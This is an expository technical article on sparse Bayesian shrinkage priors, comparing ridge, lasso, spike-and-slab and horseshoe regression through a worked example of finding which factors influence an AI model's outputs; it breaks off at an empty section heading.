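# Sparse Bayesian shrinkage priors for finding which factors influence a model's behaviour

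## Finding a few influential factors among many candidates

Sparse Bayesian shrinkage priors are assumptions that a statistician builds into a regression when many factors might influence an outcome but only a few probably do. They pull most of the estimated effects towards zero and leave a few large ones nearly unchanged. The standard example is genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few hundred patients. Researchers who study AI models face a similar problem, because a model's output may depend on many factors and researchers have a limited number of runs to work out which ones mattered.

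Suppose a researcher runs a model n times. In each run i, she records an outcome yᵢ and the settings of D candidate factors, xᵢ₁ to xᵢD. A factor may be a word in the input or a source in the model's context, such as a retrieved document, that is present in some runs and absent from others. It may also be a training example, though each run then means training the model again on a different subset of the data. In a test environment, a factor might be whether the task description mentions an evaluation. Factors can also be internal features, which are patterns in the model's activations that she can measure or switch off.

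She then fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that approximates the behaviour of the complex system:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ₁ + … + βDxᵢD + noise

The coefficient βⱼ is the effect of factor j, meaning the change in the outcome per unit change in that factor with the others held fixed. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model refused a request, logistic regression uses the same sum to model the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. Each effect is then a change in log-odds.

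The linear formula is a strong assumption. Tibshirani and Wasserman, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, call the usual conditions "highly unrealistic" and adopt them because they permit a more detailed analysis. No weighted sum exactly reproduces how a neural network combines its inputs, so an estimated effect describes the linear surrogate over the range of runs the researcher sampled.

Suppose an experiment has n = 400 runs and D = 100 factors, designed so that each factor has variance 1 and is exactly uncorrelated with the others across the runs. The noise has standard deviation 1. Five factors have true effects of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other 95 have none. Each estimated effect then has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05.

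The obvious procedure is to test each factor separately at the 5% level, which flags any estimate more than about 0.098 from zero. This produces an average of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 false positives among the 95 inert factors. It nearly always flags the four largest true effects, and it flags the effect of 0.1 about half the time. The resulting list has about nine factors, roughly half of which have no effect.

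### Where least squares breaks down

Least squares estimates effects by minimising the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed outcomes. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, gave two drawbacks. The estimates have low bias but often large variance, which makes predictions less accurate, and the method doesn't narrow many factors down to the few that matter most, as analysts would prefer. In the invented case, the squared errors of the 100 estimates add up to 0.25 on average, compared with only 0.55 for the squares of the true effects.

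That case is favourable because its factors are uncorrelated by design. If the settings vary at random, chance correlations between factors grow as the number of factors D approaches the number of runs n. For normally distributed factors, the error variance of each estimated effect is roughly 1/(n − D − 1) when the noise variance is 1. With 400 runs, the standard error is about 0.06 for 100 factors, 0.10 for 300 and 0.33 for 390. The last of these is larger than three of the five true effects. Once D exceeds n, infinitely many sets of effects fit the data perfectly, and a factor's effect can be positive in one set and negative in another.

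*Bayesian Regularization* (Polson and Sokolov, 2019) gives a two-factor example of the mechanism. Both factors equal 1 in the first run. In the second, one equals 1 and the other 1 + h, where h is tiny. The outcomes are 2 and 2 + d, so the only exact solution has effects 2 − d/h and d/h. These are 2 and 0 if d = 0, but 1 and 1 if d = h. An arbitrarily small change in one measurement can therefore move half of the first factor's effect to the second.

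### Ridge, lasso and the priors behind them

Ridge regression, which Polson and Sokolov credit to Hoerl and Kennard (1970), fixes the instability by adding a penalty to the sum of squares, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared effects. This penalizes large effects of opposite sign that nearly cancel in the predictions, which stabilizes the solution.

The penalty also corresponds to a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible different effects are before the data are seen. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outcomes under each possible set of effects. The product, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, is the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability for an effect. Analysts usually draw many samples from the posterior and compute averages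 and intervals from them (Linero and Antonelli, 2021, *The How and Why of Bayesian Nonparametric Causal Inference*).

Minimising a penalised sum of squares amounts to finding the peak of a posterior, with the penalty in the role of the negative logarithm of the prior. Ridge corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. For uncorrelated factors of unit variance, a formula from Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, gives the share of each estimate that such a prior removes:

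κ = 1 / (1 + nτ²/σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the prior and σ is that of the noise. The formula does not depend on the size of the estimate, so ridge shrinks every estimate by the same proportion. In the invented case, the best choice of τ² is the average squared effect, 0.0055, which gives a κ of 0.31, or 31% shrinkage. This improves prediction, reducing the total expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.17, but the ranking of the factors does not change. An estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.34, with a 95% credible interval from 0.26 to 0.43. The interval excludes the true effect of 0.5 because it relies on the prior, and a Gaussian this narrow almost rules out an effect of that size.

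The lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in the same 1996 paper, penalises the sum of the absolute effects. With uncorrelated factors, it subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every estimate and sets any estimate whose size is below that amount to zero. If the researcher sets the amount to 0.15, or three standard errors, on average only 0.26 of the 95 inert factors now have nonzero estimates, and the total expected error drops to 0.11. But the lasso also subtracts 0.15 from the estimates of the large effects, so 0.5 shrinks to 0.35 and 0.2 to 0.05.

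The prior that matches the lasso is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero than the Gaussian and heavier tails. A single scale parameter controls both the peak and the tails, so the prior cannot shrink small effects strongly without also making large ones very improbable. Subtracting 0.15 here requires a scale of about 0.017, and a Laplace distribution that narrow gives an effect beyond ±0.5 a probability of about one in ten trillion. A wider prior would shrink the estimates too little to remove the noise. *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (Bai, Ročková and George, 2020) reviews similar results, in which a fully Bayesian lasso often shrinks negligible effects too little and large ones too much.

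The lasso also tends to select too many factors. In one of Tibshirani's simulations, each data set had 20 observations and eight correlated factors, three of which affected the outcome. The lasso's selection included all three in 95.5% of data sets but consisted of exactly those three in only 2.5%. Best-subset selection, which compares the possible subsets of factors directly, selected exactly those three in 24% of data sets but included all three in only 53.5%.

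### Three reasons for assuming sparsity

The lasso makes sense only if most effects are zero or negligible, an assumption known as sparsity of effects. People assume sparsity because they believe it is true, because they can't estimate the effects reliably without it, or because they want results that are easier to read. A zero in the results means something different in each case.

The most demanding reason to assume sparsity is a belief that most factors have little or no effect. Bai and colleagues cite a genetic study that confirmed only seven genes with a non-negligible association with type 1 diabetes, out of the tens of thousands that such studies measure. A researcher with evidence of this kind who sets a coefficient to zero is claiming that the factor has little or no effect. Gelman (2013) doubts that such claims hold in social science, where "no effects are clean and no coefficient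 is zero".

A researcher can also assume sparsity for statistical reasons, without believing that most effects are really zero. Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright (2015) call this the "bet on sparsity" in *Statistical Learning with Sparsity*. If only a few effects are real, the lasso can estimate them reasonably well without knowing in advance which ones they are. If all of them are real and the number of candidate factors D is much larger than the number of runs n, no method can estimate them accurately, so assuming sparsity loses little. When sparsity is assumed for this reason, an estimate of zero means that there were too few runs to show an effect.

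The argument for assuming sparsity is convincing when factors far outnumber runs, but weaker when they do not. Tibshirani's simulations show how much the result depends on the true effects. With 20 observations and eight equal effects of 0.85, ridge had a median squared error of 2.30, against 5.30 for the lasso. With one large effect instead, the lasso's error was 0.89 and ridge's was 3.53. A researcher with 400 runs and 100 factors could therefore lose accuracy by assuming sparsity if many of the factors matter.

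A short list of factors is also easier to read, since a person can check five by hand but not a hundred. Hastie and colleagues used a lasso to sort samples from 349 cancer patients into 15 classes by the activity of 4,718 genes. The model used 254 genes and misclassified about 10% of samples in cross-validation, compared with 13% for a support vector machine that used all the genes. That is a good reason to prefer the short list, but it isn't evidence that the other 4,464 genes are irrelevant to cancer, because the lasso can drop a gene merely because a correlated one carries the same information. Someone who wants only a readable answer could also fit a model with all the factors and report the largest effects.

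### The spike-and-slab prior

A researcher who believes that most effects are zero can express that belief directly with a spike-and-slab prior. Each effect is exactly zero with probability 1 − θ (the spike), and with probability θ it comes from a wide distribution (the slab), often a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation c. An on-off indicator for each factor records which case applies. Some versions replace the exact zero with a very narrow distribution around zero.

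The lasso also returns exact zeros, but Hastie and colleagues point out that these occur only at the peak of the posterior. Under a Laplace prior, neither the posterior mean nor samples from the posterior are sparse. Posterior samples contain exact zeros only if the prior gives positive probability to the value zero.

With a spike-and-slab prior, the posterior includes the probability that each factor's indicator is on. Linero and Antonelli suggest using this posterior inclusion probability to measure a factor's importance. For the invented case, we set θ = 0.05 and c = 0.33, which match the five true effects. The table compares the three methods, with the same ridge and lasso settings as before.

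| Least-squares estimate | Ridge | Lasso | Spike-and-slab posterior mean | Posterior inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.49 | above 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.39 | above 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.29 | above 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The large estimates are barely shrunk, and the credible interval for the largest, 0.39 to 0.59, now covers the true value. The estimate of 0.1 in the bottom row is two standard errors from zero and would pass a conventional test, but its inclusion probability is still 5%, the same as its prior probability. Noise and the slab are about equally likely to produce an estimate of that size, so observing it hardly changes the odds. The method will usually miss the real effect of 0.1.

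These figures depend on θ and c, and Piironen and Vehtari list sensitivity to such choices among the drawbacks of the method. If the slab is too narrow, large effects shrink much as they do under ridge, as *Bayesian l_0-regularized Least Squares* (2017) also notes. With c = 0.05, every large estimate in the table would lose half its size. If the slab is too wide, it spreads its probability over enormous effects and leaves little for moderate ones. With c = 10, the inclusion probability of the 0.2 estimate therefore falls from 95% to 44%. The inclusion rate θ is easier to handle. Analysts commonly give it its own prior and let the data inform it. Linero and Antonelli note that with θ near 1 the model behaves like ridge, so it can adapt if most effects are real.

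The bigger problem is computation. Each of the D indicators can be on or off, which makes 2 to the power D possible models, or about 10³⁰ for 100 factors. This is not a problem in the invented case, because the factors are uncorrelated and, for fixed θ, c and σ, a short formula applies to each one separately. When factors are correlated, whether one belongs in the model depends on which others are in it, and the exact posterior is a sum over every subset. Even finding the single most probable subset is NP-hard, as Polson and Sokolov note, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Best-subset selection has to search the same subsets, and Hastie and colleagues put its practical limit at about 50 factors. Samplers and approximations can concentrate on the more probable subsets, but Bai and colleagues still describe a full exploration in high dimensions as potentially prohibitive.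 The horseshoe prior avoids the search by replacing each on-off indicator with a continuous scale.

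## How the horseshoe prior separates large effects from noise

The continuous scale that the horseshoe gives each effect is a positive number λⱼ, called its local scale. A single global scale τ multiplies all the local scales:

βⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²λⱼ²)

λⱼ ~ half-Cauchy(0, 1)

The half-Cauchy distribution has density 2/(π(1 + λ²)) for positive λ. Half of its values lie below 1, but its tail is so heavy that about 3.3% exceed 19 and 0.6% exceed 100. A small τ pulls all the effects towards zero, while an occasional very large λⱼ lets a single effect stay large. Priors with this structure are called global-local shrinkage priors. Carvalho, Polson and Scott proposed the horseshoe prior in *Handling Sparsity via the Horseshoe* (2009) and worked out more of its theory in *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals* (2010).

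Piironen and Vehtari write the spike-and-slab prior in the same form, but with λⱼ restricted to 0 or 1 and the slab's standard deviation c in place of τ. Continuous scales let a sampler adjust gradually, which helps mainly when factors are correlated. In *Fast Exact Bayesian Inference for Sparse Signals in the Normal Sequence Model*, van Erven and Szabo (2020) computed spike-and-slab posteriors for 100,000 uncorrelated effects to guaranteed accuracy on a laptop within half an hour.

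### The shrinkage factor

Suppose the factors are uncorrelated and factor j has variance sⱼ². Its least-squares estimate then varies around the true effect with variance σ²/(nsⱼ²). For a given local scale, the prior for the effect is a Gaussian with variance τ²λⱼ². Bayes' rule weights the estimate and the prior mean of zero by the inverse of their variances, so the posterior mean is the estimate multiplied by τ²λⱼ² / (τ²λⱼ² + σ²/(nsⱼ²)). The share that the prior removes is the shrinkage factor:

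κⱼ = 1 / (1 + nτ²sⱼ²λⱼ²/σ²)

Setting every λⱼ and sⱼ to 1 gives the ridge formula. A factor with a larger variance has a smaller κⱼ, so Piironen and Vehtari usually rescale all factors to variance 1.

The half-Cauchy distribution for λⱼ implies a distribution for κⱼ. Let a = τ√n sⱼ/σ, which is the global scale measured in standard errors, and take a = 1. Then κ = 1/(1 + λ²), so λ = √((1 − κ)/κ), and the half-Cauchy density at that point is 2κ/π. Changing variables from λ to κ multiplies the density by |dλ/dκ| = 1/(2κ√(κ(1 − κ))). The result is

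p(κ) = 1 / (π√(κ(1 − κ)))

κ follows the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Its density is lowest at κ = 1/2 and rises without limit as κ approaches 0 or 1, and this U shape gave the horseshoe prior its name. Before seeing any data, the researcher expects most factors' estimates to be shrunk either very little or almost to zero, although a third of the probability still lies between κ = 1/4 and κ = 3/4.

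Other values of a multiply this density by a/(1 − (1 − a²)κ), which raises one side of the U and lowers the other. In the invented case of 400 runs and 100 factors, a guess of about five real effects corresponds to τ = 0.00263, which makes a equal to 1/19. Compared with the symmetric case, the density is then 19 times higher near complete shrinkage and 19 times lower near no shrinkage. A local scale of 1 gives a κ of 0.997, a scale of 19 gives 0.5 and a scale of 100 gives 0.035. Under this prior, a factor has a 90% chance of losing more than nine-tenths of its estimate and a 3.3% chance of losing less than half.

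The researcher doesn't know the local scales and has to infer them from the data. If z is an estimate divided by its standard error, the probability density of z for a given κ is proportional to √κ · exp(−κz²/2). An estimate of 0.05, which is one standard error, is 3.3 times as probable with a local scale of 1 as with a scale of 100. An estimate of 0.5, which is ten standard errors, is about 10²⁰ times as probable with a scale of 100 as with a scale of 1. The posterior mean averages κ over all possible scales, weighting each scale by its prior density and by how well it explains the estimate.

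Zhai and Ročková (2026), in *Horseshoe Predictive Inference*, describe the switch through the posterior density of λ, which always has a peak at zero. As the estimate grows, a second peak appears at a large λ, and it becomes the dominant one once the estimate reaches the order of √(ln(1/a)) standard errors.

### Four treatments of the same estimate

van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2014), in *The Horseshoe Estimator*, express the posterior mean as a ratio of two one-dimensional integrals, which a computer can evaluate directly. The last column below uses their formula with τ = 0.00263. The other columns keep the earlier settings.

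| Least-squares estimate | Standard errors from zero | Ridge | Lasso | Spike-and-slab | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Ridge and the lasso both shrink the estimate of 0.5 by about 30%. The horseshoe shrinks it by only 2% but shrinks the estimate of 0.05 by 96%, much like the spike-and-slab. The horseshoe's total expected squared error over the 100 effects is about 0.03, compared with 0.11 for the lasso and 0.17 for ridge. The 0.03 is somewhat optimistic, because the value of τ assumes the correct number of real effects.

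The two sparse priors differ most in the middle rows. The horseshoe halves an estimate of 0.175, which is 3.5 standard errors. The spike-and-slab inclusion probability reaches 50% at a smaller estimate, about 3.15 standard errors. Its slab has a standard deviation of 0.33 and concentrates on effects of the size that occur here. The horseshoe spreads its tail over much larger effects and has about a third as much prior density at 0.2. Using the horseshoe therefore loses some power if the researcher knows roughly how large the real effects are, but may gain some if they would have guessed the slab width badly.

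The share of an estimate that remains after shrinkage, 1 − κ, acts much like an inclusion probability. Bhadra, Datta and colleagues (2017), in *Lasso Meets Horseshoe*, call it a pseudo posterior inclusion probability, because the model doesn't define whether a factor is included. For an estimate of 0.1, it averages 0.07, while the true inclusion probability under the spike-and-slab is 0.05. For an estimate of 0.2, it averages 0.74, and the inclusion probability is 0.95. The horseshoe's posterior samples contain no exact zeros, so a researcher who wants a list of factors needs a further rule to choose them.

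### A peak at zero and heavy tails

The horseshoe density for an effect has no simple formula, but Carvalho and colleagues bound it closely. With τ = 1 and K = 1/√(2π³), or about 0.127, it satisfies

(K/2) · ln(1 + 4/β²) < p(β) < K · ln(1 + 2/β²)

Both bounds go to infinity as β approaches zero, but only logarithmically. Far from zero, both fall off like 1/β², as a Cauchy density does.

The prior's tails determine how much it shrinks large estimates. Let m(z) be the probability density of an estimate z, measured in standard errors, after averaging over the prior. Carvalho and colleagues prove that the posterior mean equals z plus the slope of ln m(z), extending a known identity to priors whose density is infinite at zero. The slope is proportional to z under a Gaussian prior, which therefore removes a fixed percentage of the estimate, and nearly constant for large z under a Laplace prior,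 which removes a nearly fixed amount. The horseshoe's tails fall off as 1/β², so its slope is about −2/z for large z and it removes less as the estimate grows. It removes about 0.2 of a standard error from an estimate of ten standard errors, or 0.01 in the invented case, and half as much from an estimate of twenty.

Heavy tails don't help a prior shrink noise. A Cauchy prior placed directly on the effects has tails like the horseshoe's but a finite density at zero, and Carvalho and colleagues show that it puts much less probability on nearly complete shrinkage than the horseshoe does. Theorists disagree about whether the density at zero has to be infinite. *Horseshoe Priors and MDP* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) cites a 2010 result by Polson and Scott that a prior needs an infinite density at zero to approach the best possible error as sparse problems grow. Van der Pas, Kleijn and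 van der Vaart suspect that a finite peak with enough probability near zero might work as well if the researcher chooses the global scale carefully, but their proofs don't settle the question.

Most priors related to the horseshoe vary the same two features. Some divide a common total among the effects, whereas the horseshoe draws each local scale independently.

| Prior | Construction | Density at zero | Tails |
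|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Exponential distribution for each effect's variance | Finite | Exponential |
| Normal-gamma | Gamma distribution for each effect's variance | Infinite if the gamma's shape parameter is 1/2 or less | Exponential |
| Dirichlet-Laplace | Laplace effects whose scales are random shares of a common total | Infinite at the usual settings | Thinner than the horseshoe's |
| Horseshoe | Half-Cauchy local scales | Infinite | Like 1/β² |
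| Horseshoe+ | Half-Cauchy local scales, each with a half-Cauchy scale of its own | Infinite, with a sharper peak | Slightly heavier than the horseshoe's |
| R2-D2 | Beta prior on the share of variance the factors explain, divided at random among them | Infinite if the division is uneven enough | A power of β that the researcher can set |

The normal-gamma prior can shrink noise very strongly, but its exponential tails still shrink large effects by a roughly constant amount. The R2-D2 prior suits a researcher who knows how predictable the outcome is but has no view on how many effects are real. In the invented case, the factors explain 0.55/1.55 of the variance, or about 35%.

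The extra layer in the horseshoe+ separates effects from noise more sharply. Polson and colleagues expect this to help most when only a handful of effects are real, and they see little difference when more than about 5% are. In the invented case, about 5% of the effects are real.

Some evidence suggests that a prior's settings matter as much as the choice of family. van der Pas and colleagues describe a simulation by the inventors of the Dirichlet-Laplace prior, with 1,000 effects, of which ten equalled 10 and another 90 shared a value that varied between 2 and 7. The horseshoe beat the Dirichlet-Laplace at all but the largest of these values when the Dirichlet-Laplace's concentration parameter was 1/1,000, but the two priors performed about the same when it was 1/2.

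### What the theorems guarantee

Most of the theory concerns a simplified problem with one normally distributed estimate per effect and independent errors of known size. The invented case has this form, but a regression with correlated factors does not.

Carvalho and colleagues prove that the horseshoe is tail robust for this problem. For a known τ, the horseshoe never shrinks an estimate by more than a fixed amount, and the shrinkage goes to zero as the estimate grows. In the invented case, the largest reduction is about 0.11, for estimates near 0.14. The expected squared error is therefore bounded for any true effects, sparse or not. The proof requires a normal likelihood. In logistic regression, the data may barely limit how large an effect can be, and leaving large effects alone then becomes a weakness. The slab of the regularized horseshoe is designed to fix this.

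A bound of this kind doesn't show that the horseshoe is better than other methods, so the usual benchmark is the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. Suppose at most p of D effects are nonzero. When D and p both grow and p/D goes to zero, the worst-case total error of any method is at least about 2p ln(D/p) squared standard errors. For p = 5 and D = 100, this is about 30 squared standard errors, or 0.075 on the scale of the invented case, compared with 0.25 for least squares.

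Van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that the horseshoe's posterior mean comes within a factor of two of this limit if the global scale is p/D standard errors. The value used above, 1/19 of a standard error, is close to that. They also proved that the whole posterior contracts around the true effects at the minimax rate, meaning that nearly all of its probability ends up within a distance of that order. The peak of the lasso's posterior comes close to the minimax error, but the rest of the distribution contracts much more slowly.

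These results assume that the researcher knows p, which she rarely does. *Adaptive posterior contraction rates for the horseshoe* (van der Pas, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2017) removes this assumption by either estimating the global scale from the data or giving it a prior, in both cases restricting it to between 1/D and 1 standard errors. The posterior then contracts at a rate of p ln D, slightly slower than p ln(D/p). The version with a prior also requires the prior to put enough probability near the best value of the global scale. A half-Cauchy prior cut off at those limits does this only if p is at least of order ln D. With fewer real effects, the guaranteed rate is slower by a further logarithmic factor.

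Such theorems describe how error grows as problems get larger, and are much less informative about the error in a particular experiment with 100 factors. They also don't guarantee that the credible interval for any single effect is reliable, and they don't cover the case in which a substantial share of the effects is nonzero. The rates aren't unique to the horseshoe either. Bhadra and colleagues review later proofs that extend them to a broad class of global-local priors and to the spike-and-slab lasso. Some of these priors have exponential tails. The reasons to choose the horseshoe over similar priors therefore have more to do with simulation results and convenience than with these rates.

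Zhai and Ročková obtained a sharper result for prediction. The task is to predict the distribution of a second noisy measurement of each effect from the first. They score the prediction by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If p is known and the global scale is set accordingly, the ratio of the horseshoe's worst-case error to the minimax error approaches one, so the two errors match in their constant as well as their rate. They believe this is the first such result for a continuous prior.

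With p unknown, their guarantee covers only cases in which every nonzero effect exceeds a minimum size. In their simulations, when some real effects were weak, the posterior for the global scale τ followed the number of strong effects more than the total number of nonzero ones. This suggests why weak effects cause problems, and it makes an estimate of τ a poor guide to how many factors have any effect.

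### The detection threshold

How large must an effect be before any of these methods can distinguish it from noise? With D candidates, an estimate has to stand out from the largest of D noisy values. The probability that normal noise exceeds t standard errors in either direction is roughly √(2/π) · exp(−t²/2)/t. At t = √(2 ln D) the exponential equals 1/D, so the expected number of purely noisy estimates beyond t is about 0.8/t, which is less than one for all but the smallest D. The detection threshold is therefore

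√(2 ln D) × standard error

For 100 factors, the threshold is 3.03 standard errors, or 0.152 in the invented case. On average, 0.23 of the 95 inert factors exceed it, compared with 4.75 false positives at the conventional 5% level. The true effect of 0.1 is only two standard errors from zero. Its estimate reaches the threshold in about 15% of experiments, so the horseshoe usually shrinks it towards zero along with the noise. The estimate of the 0.2 effect exceeds the threshold in about 83% of experiments, and the estimates of the three larger effects almost always do.

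The threshold depends only weakly on the number of candidate factors, D, because it grows with the square root of log D. If the standard error stayed at 0.05, going from 100 factors to 10,000 would raise the threshold from 0.152 to 0.215. The number of runs has more influence. Increasing it from 400 to about 920 lowers the threshold for 100 factors to 0.1, though the estimate of an effect of exactly that size still exceeds the threshold only half the time.

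The horseshoe also makes its largest errors on effects close to the threshold. Van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart simulated sets of 400 effects in which 5%, 10% or 50% had the same nonzero value, from 1 to 10 standard errors. In all three settings the squared error peaked near 3.5 standard errors, which is the threshold for 400 candidates. Removing smaller effects causes limited error, and larger effects are barely shrunk, but an effect at the threshold is big enough to matter and is often shrunk as if it were noise.

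The threshold √(2 ln D) depends on the number of candidates, but a cutoff for testing a single effect can instead be based on the number of runs, n. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) derives the cutoff that minimises the average loss from false positives and missed effects. Its square is ln n plus a bounded term. Statisticians call this the moderate deviation scale, because it lies between a fixed cutoff, such as 1.96, and the much larger cutoffs suited to effects that are all far from zero. For a Cauchy prior, Polson and colleagues give the cutoff as √(ln(πn/2)). With 400 runs this is 2.54 standard errors, or 0.127. It is lower than 0.152 because it ignores the number of factors, and on average about one of the 95 inert factors would pass it.

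According to *Bayes Risk for Goodness of Fit Tests* (2026), this cutoff is optimal only if the prior probability of a deviation from the null smaller than a small distance ε falls as a power of ε. If the prior assumes that every real effect is well separated from zero, a stricter cutoff is better.

Polson and colleagues argue that the horseshoe gives the same cutoff as the Cauchy prior, including the constant. They concede that the horseshoe's infinite variance violates a condition of the theorem they rely on, but say that only the density near the cutoff matters. However, they derive the constant using an approximation to the horseshoe density that holds only for effects much smaller than one standard error, and they apply it at a cutoff above two standard errors. The √(ln n) scale may well carry over to the horseshoe, but the exact figure of 2.54 has firm support only for the Cauchy prior.

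## Setting the expected number of influential factors

In the invented case, a global scale of τ = 0.00263 corresponds to a guess that about five of the 100 factors matter. The researcher has to build this guess into τ because the local scales follow the same half-Cauchy distribution whether they expect five influential factors or fifty. Piironen and Vehtari derived a formula that converts a guessed number of influential factors into a value of τ.

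They define the effective number of nonzero effects as the sum of the shares that survive shrinkage:

m_eff = (1 − κ₁) + (1 − κ₂) + … + (1 − κ_D)

A factor that keeps its whole estimate adds 1 to the sum, and a factor that loses all of it adds 0. For factors of variance 1, the surviving share is 1 − κ = a²λ²/(1 + a²λ²), where a = τ√n/σ is again the global scale in standard errors. To find its prior mean, multiply this share by the half-Cauchy density 2/(π(1 + λ²)) and integrate over λ. Partial fractions turn the product into

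(2/π) · a²/(a² − 1) · [1/(1 + λ²) − 1/(1 + a²λ²)]

The two terms in the bracket integrate to π/2 and π/(2a), and the result simplifies to a/(1 + a). With D factors, the prior mean and variance of m_eff are

E(m_eff) = D · a/(1 + a)

Var(m_eff) = D · a/(2(1 + a)²)

Setting the mean equal to p₀, the guessed number of influential factors, gives a = p₀/(D − p₀). These are the prior odds that a factor matters. In terms of τ, the reference value is

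τ₀ = p₀/(D − p₀) × σ/√n

For p₀ = 5, D = 100, n = 400 and σ = 1, this is 5/95 × 1/20 = 0.00263. The prior mean of m_eff is then 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.5.

Because m_eff is a sum of fractions, it can differ from the number of factors that stand out. The ridge fit of the invented case keeps 69% of every estimate, so its m_eff is 69 even though no factor stands out. The horseshoe's shrinkage factors usually lie near 0 or 1, which makes the sum closer to a count. But under the prior with τ₀ = 0.00263, the expected number of factors that keep more than half of their estimates is only 3.3. The rest of the expected m_eff of five comes from small fractions of many other factors.

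Under the formula, the appropriate τ also depends on the number of runs. If the researcher keeps τ at 0.00263 but collects 1,600 runs, a doubles and the expected number of active factors rises to 9.5. To keep it at five, she has to halve τ. p₀ is therefore best understood as a guess at how many effects this experiment can distinguish from zero. If many small effects are real, more runs will detect more of them, so p₀ should increase with the number of runs.

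The derivation assumes a linear model with uncorrelated factors, and many applications violate these assumptions. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), which studies patient subgroups in clinical trials, notes that its own model does not meet them and instead reports the effect sizes that a chosen scale implies. With τ₀ = 0.03, the prior for the size of an effect has a median of 0.02 and a 95% quantile of 0.68, and a researcher can judge whether these values are plausible.

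The researcher can also simulate the number of influential factors by drawing τ and the local scales from their priors, computing the shrinkage factors and adding up the surviving shares. *R2 Priors for Grouped Variance Decomposition in High-dimensional Regression* (2025) does this separately for each group of factors, so the researcher could set one expected number for the words in a prompt and another for the retrieved documents. *Identifying treatment effect heterogeneity in dose-finding trials using Bayesian hierarchical models* (2018) suggests starting from a spike-and-slab prior with the desired inclusion probability and choosing the global scale that brings the horseshoe closest to that prior.

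### A prior for the global scale

Fixing τ at τ₀ treats a rough guess as certain. The researcher could estimate τ from the data instead, but the value that makes the data most probable can collapse to zero when very few effects are real. Cross-validation avoids this but ignores the remaining uncertainty about τ. Piironen and Vehtari therefore prefer to give τ its own prior.

For years the usual prior for τ was a half-Cauchy distribution with scale 1, which Carvalho and colleagues had recommended. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) defends the half-Cauchy shape as a compromise that performs very well for effects near zero without losing much elsewhere. The scale of 1 is harder to defend, because it puts the median at τ = 1, which in the invented case gives a = 20 and an expected 95 active factors out of 100.

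Each value of τ gives an expected number of active factors. The table shows how this number varies under each of four priors for τ in the invented case.

| Prior for τ | Median expected number | Chance that it exceeds 10 | Chance that it exceeds 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at τ₀ | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-normal, scale τ₀ | 3.4 | 3.5% | Almost 0 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale τ₀ | 5 | 28% | 3.3% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 95 | 99.6% | 97% |

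The prior in the last row implies a strong belief that most factors matter, even though it looks uninformative about τ. Piironen and Vehtari recommend the half-Cauchy with scale τ₀ as a default. It centres on the guessed number of influential factors but allows the true number to be much higher.

The formula includes the noise level σ so that τ scales with the units of the data. If a researcher rescales a model's scores from 0–1 to 0–100, the effects and the noise both grow a hundredfold, and τ must grow with them. Piironen and Vehtari tested what happens without the factor σ by dividing simulated data by ten. With τ fixed at p₀/(D − p₀), the estimates became clearly worse. Their data had 400 effects, 20 of them real, and by the formula for m_eff the expected number of active effects rose from 20 to about 138.

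### Yes-or-no outcomes

A yes-or-no outcome has no noise standard deviation to put into the formula. Piironen and Vehtari replace σ² with a pseudo-variance, the variance of a normal measurement that would carry the same information. The information in a normal measurement is the curvature of its log-likelihood, 1/σ². In logistic regression, a run with probability μ of a yes has curvature μ(1 − μ), so its pseudo-variance is

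σ̃² = 1/(μ(1 − μ))

The probability μ differs between runs, but a single overall rate is usually good enough. With 400 runs, 100 factors and p₀ = 5, a behaviour that occurs in half of the runs has a pseudo-variance of 4, which gives τ₀ = 0.0053. If the behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, the pseudo-variance is 21 and τ₀ is 0.0121.

The larger values of τ₀ reflect larger standard errors, not a more permissive prior. The standard error is about 0.10 for the common behaviour and 0.23 for the rare one, so the detection threshold for 100 factors is about 0.30 and 0.70 respectively. An effect of 0.70 doubles the odds of the behaviour for each standard deviation of the factor, so 400 runs can reveal only strong influences on a behaviour this rare. Matching the precision for the common behaviour would take about five times as many runs.

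In the earlier paper *On the Hyperprior Choice for the Global Shrinkage Parameter*, Piironen and Vehtari (2016) used σ = 2 for all yes-or-no data. This corresponds to a pseudo-variance of 4, the smallest possible value, so it makes τ₀ too small. The error is minor for balanced outcomes, but for a behaviour seen in 5% of runs it lowers the expected number of factors from the intended five to 2.2.

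### The regularized horseshoe

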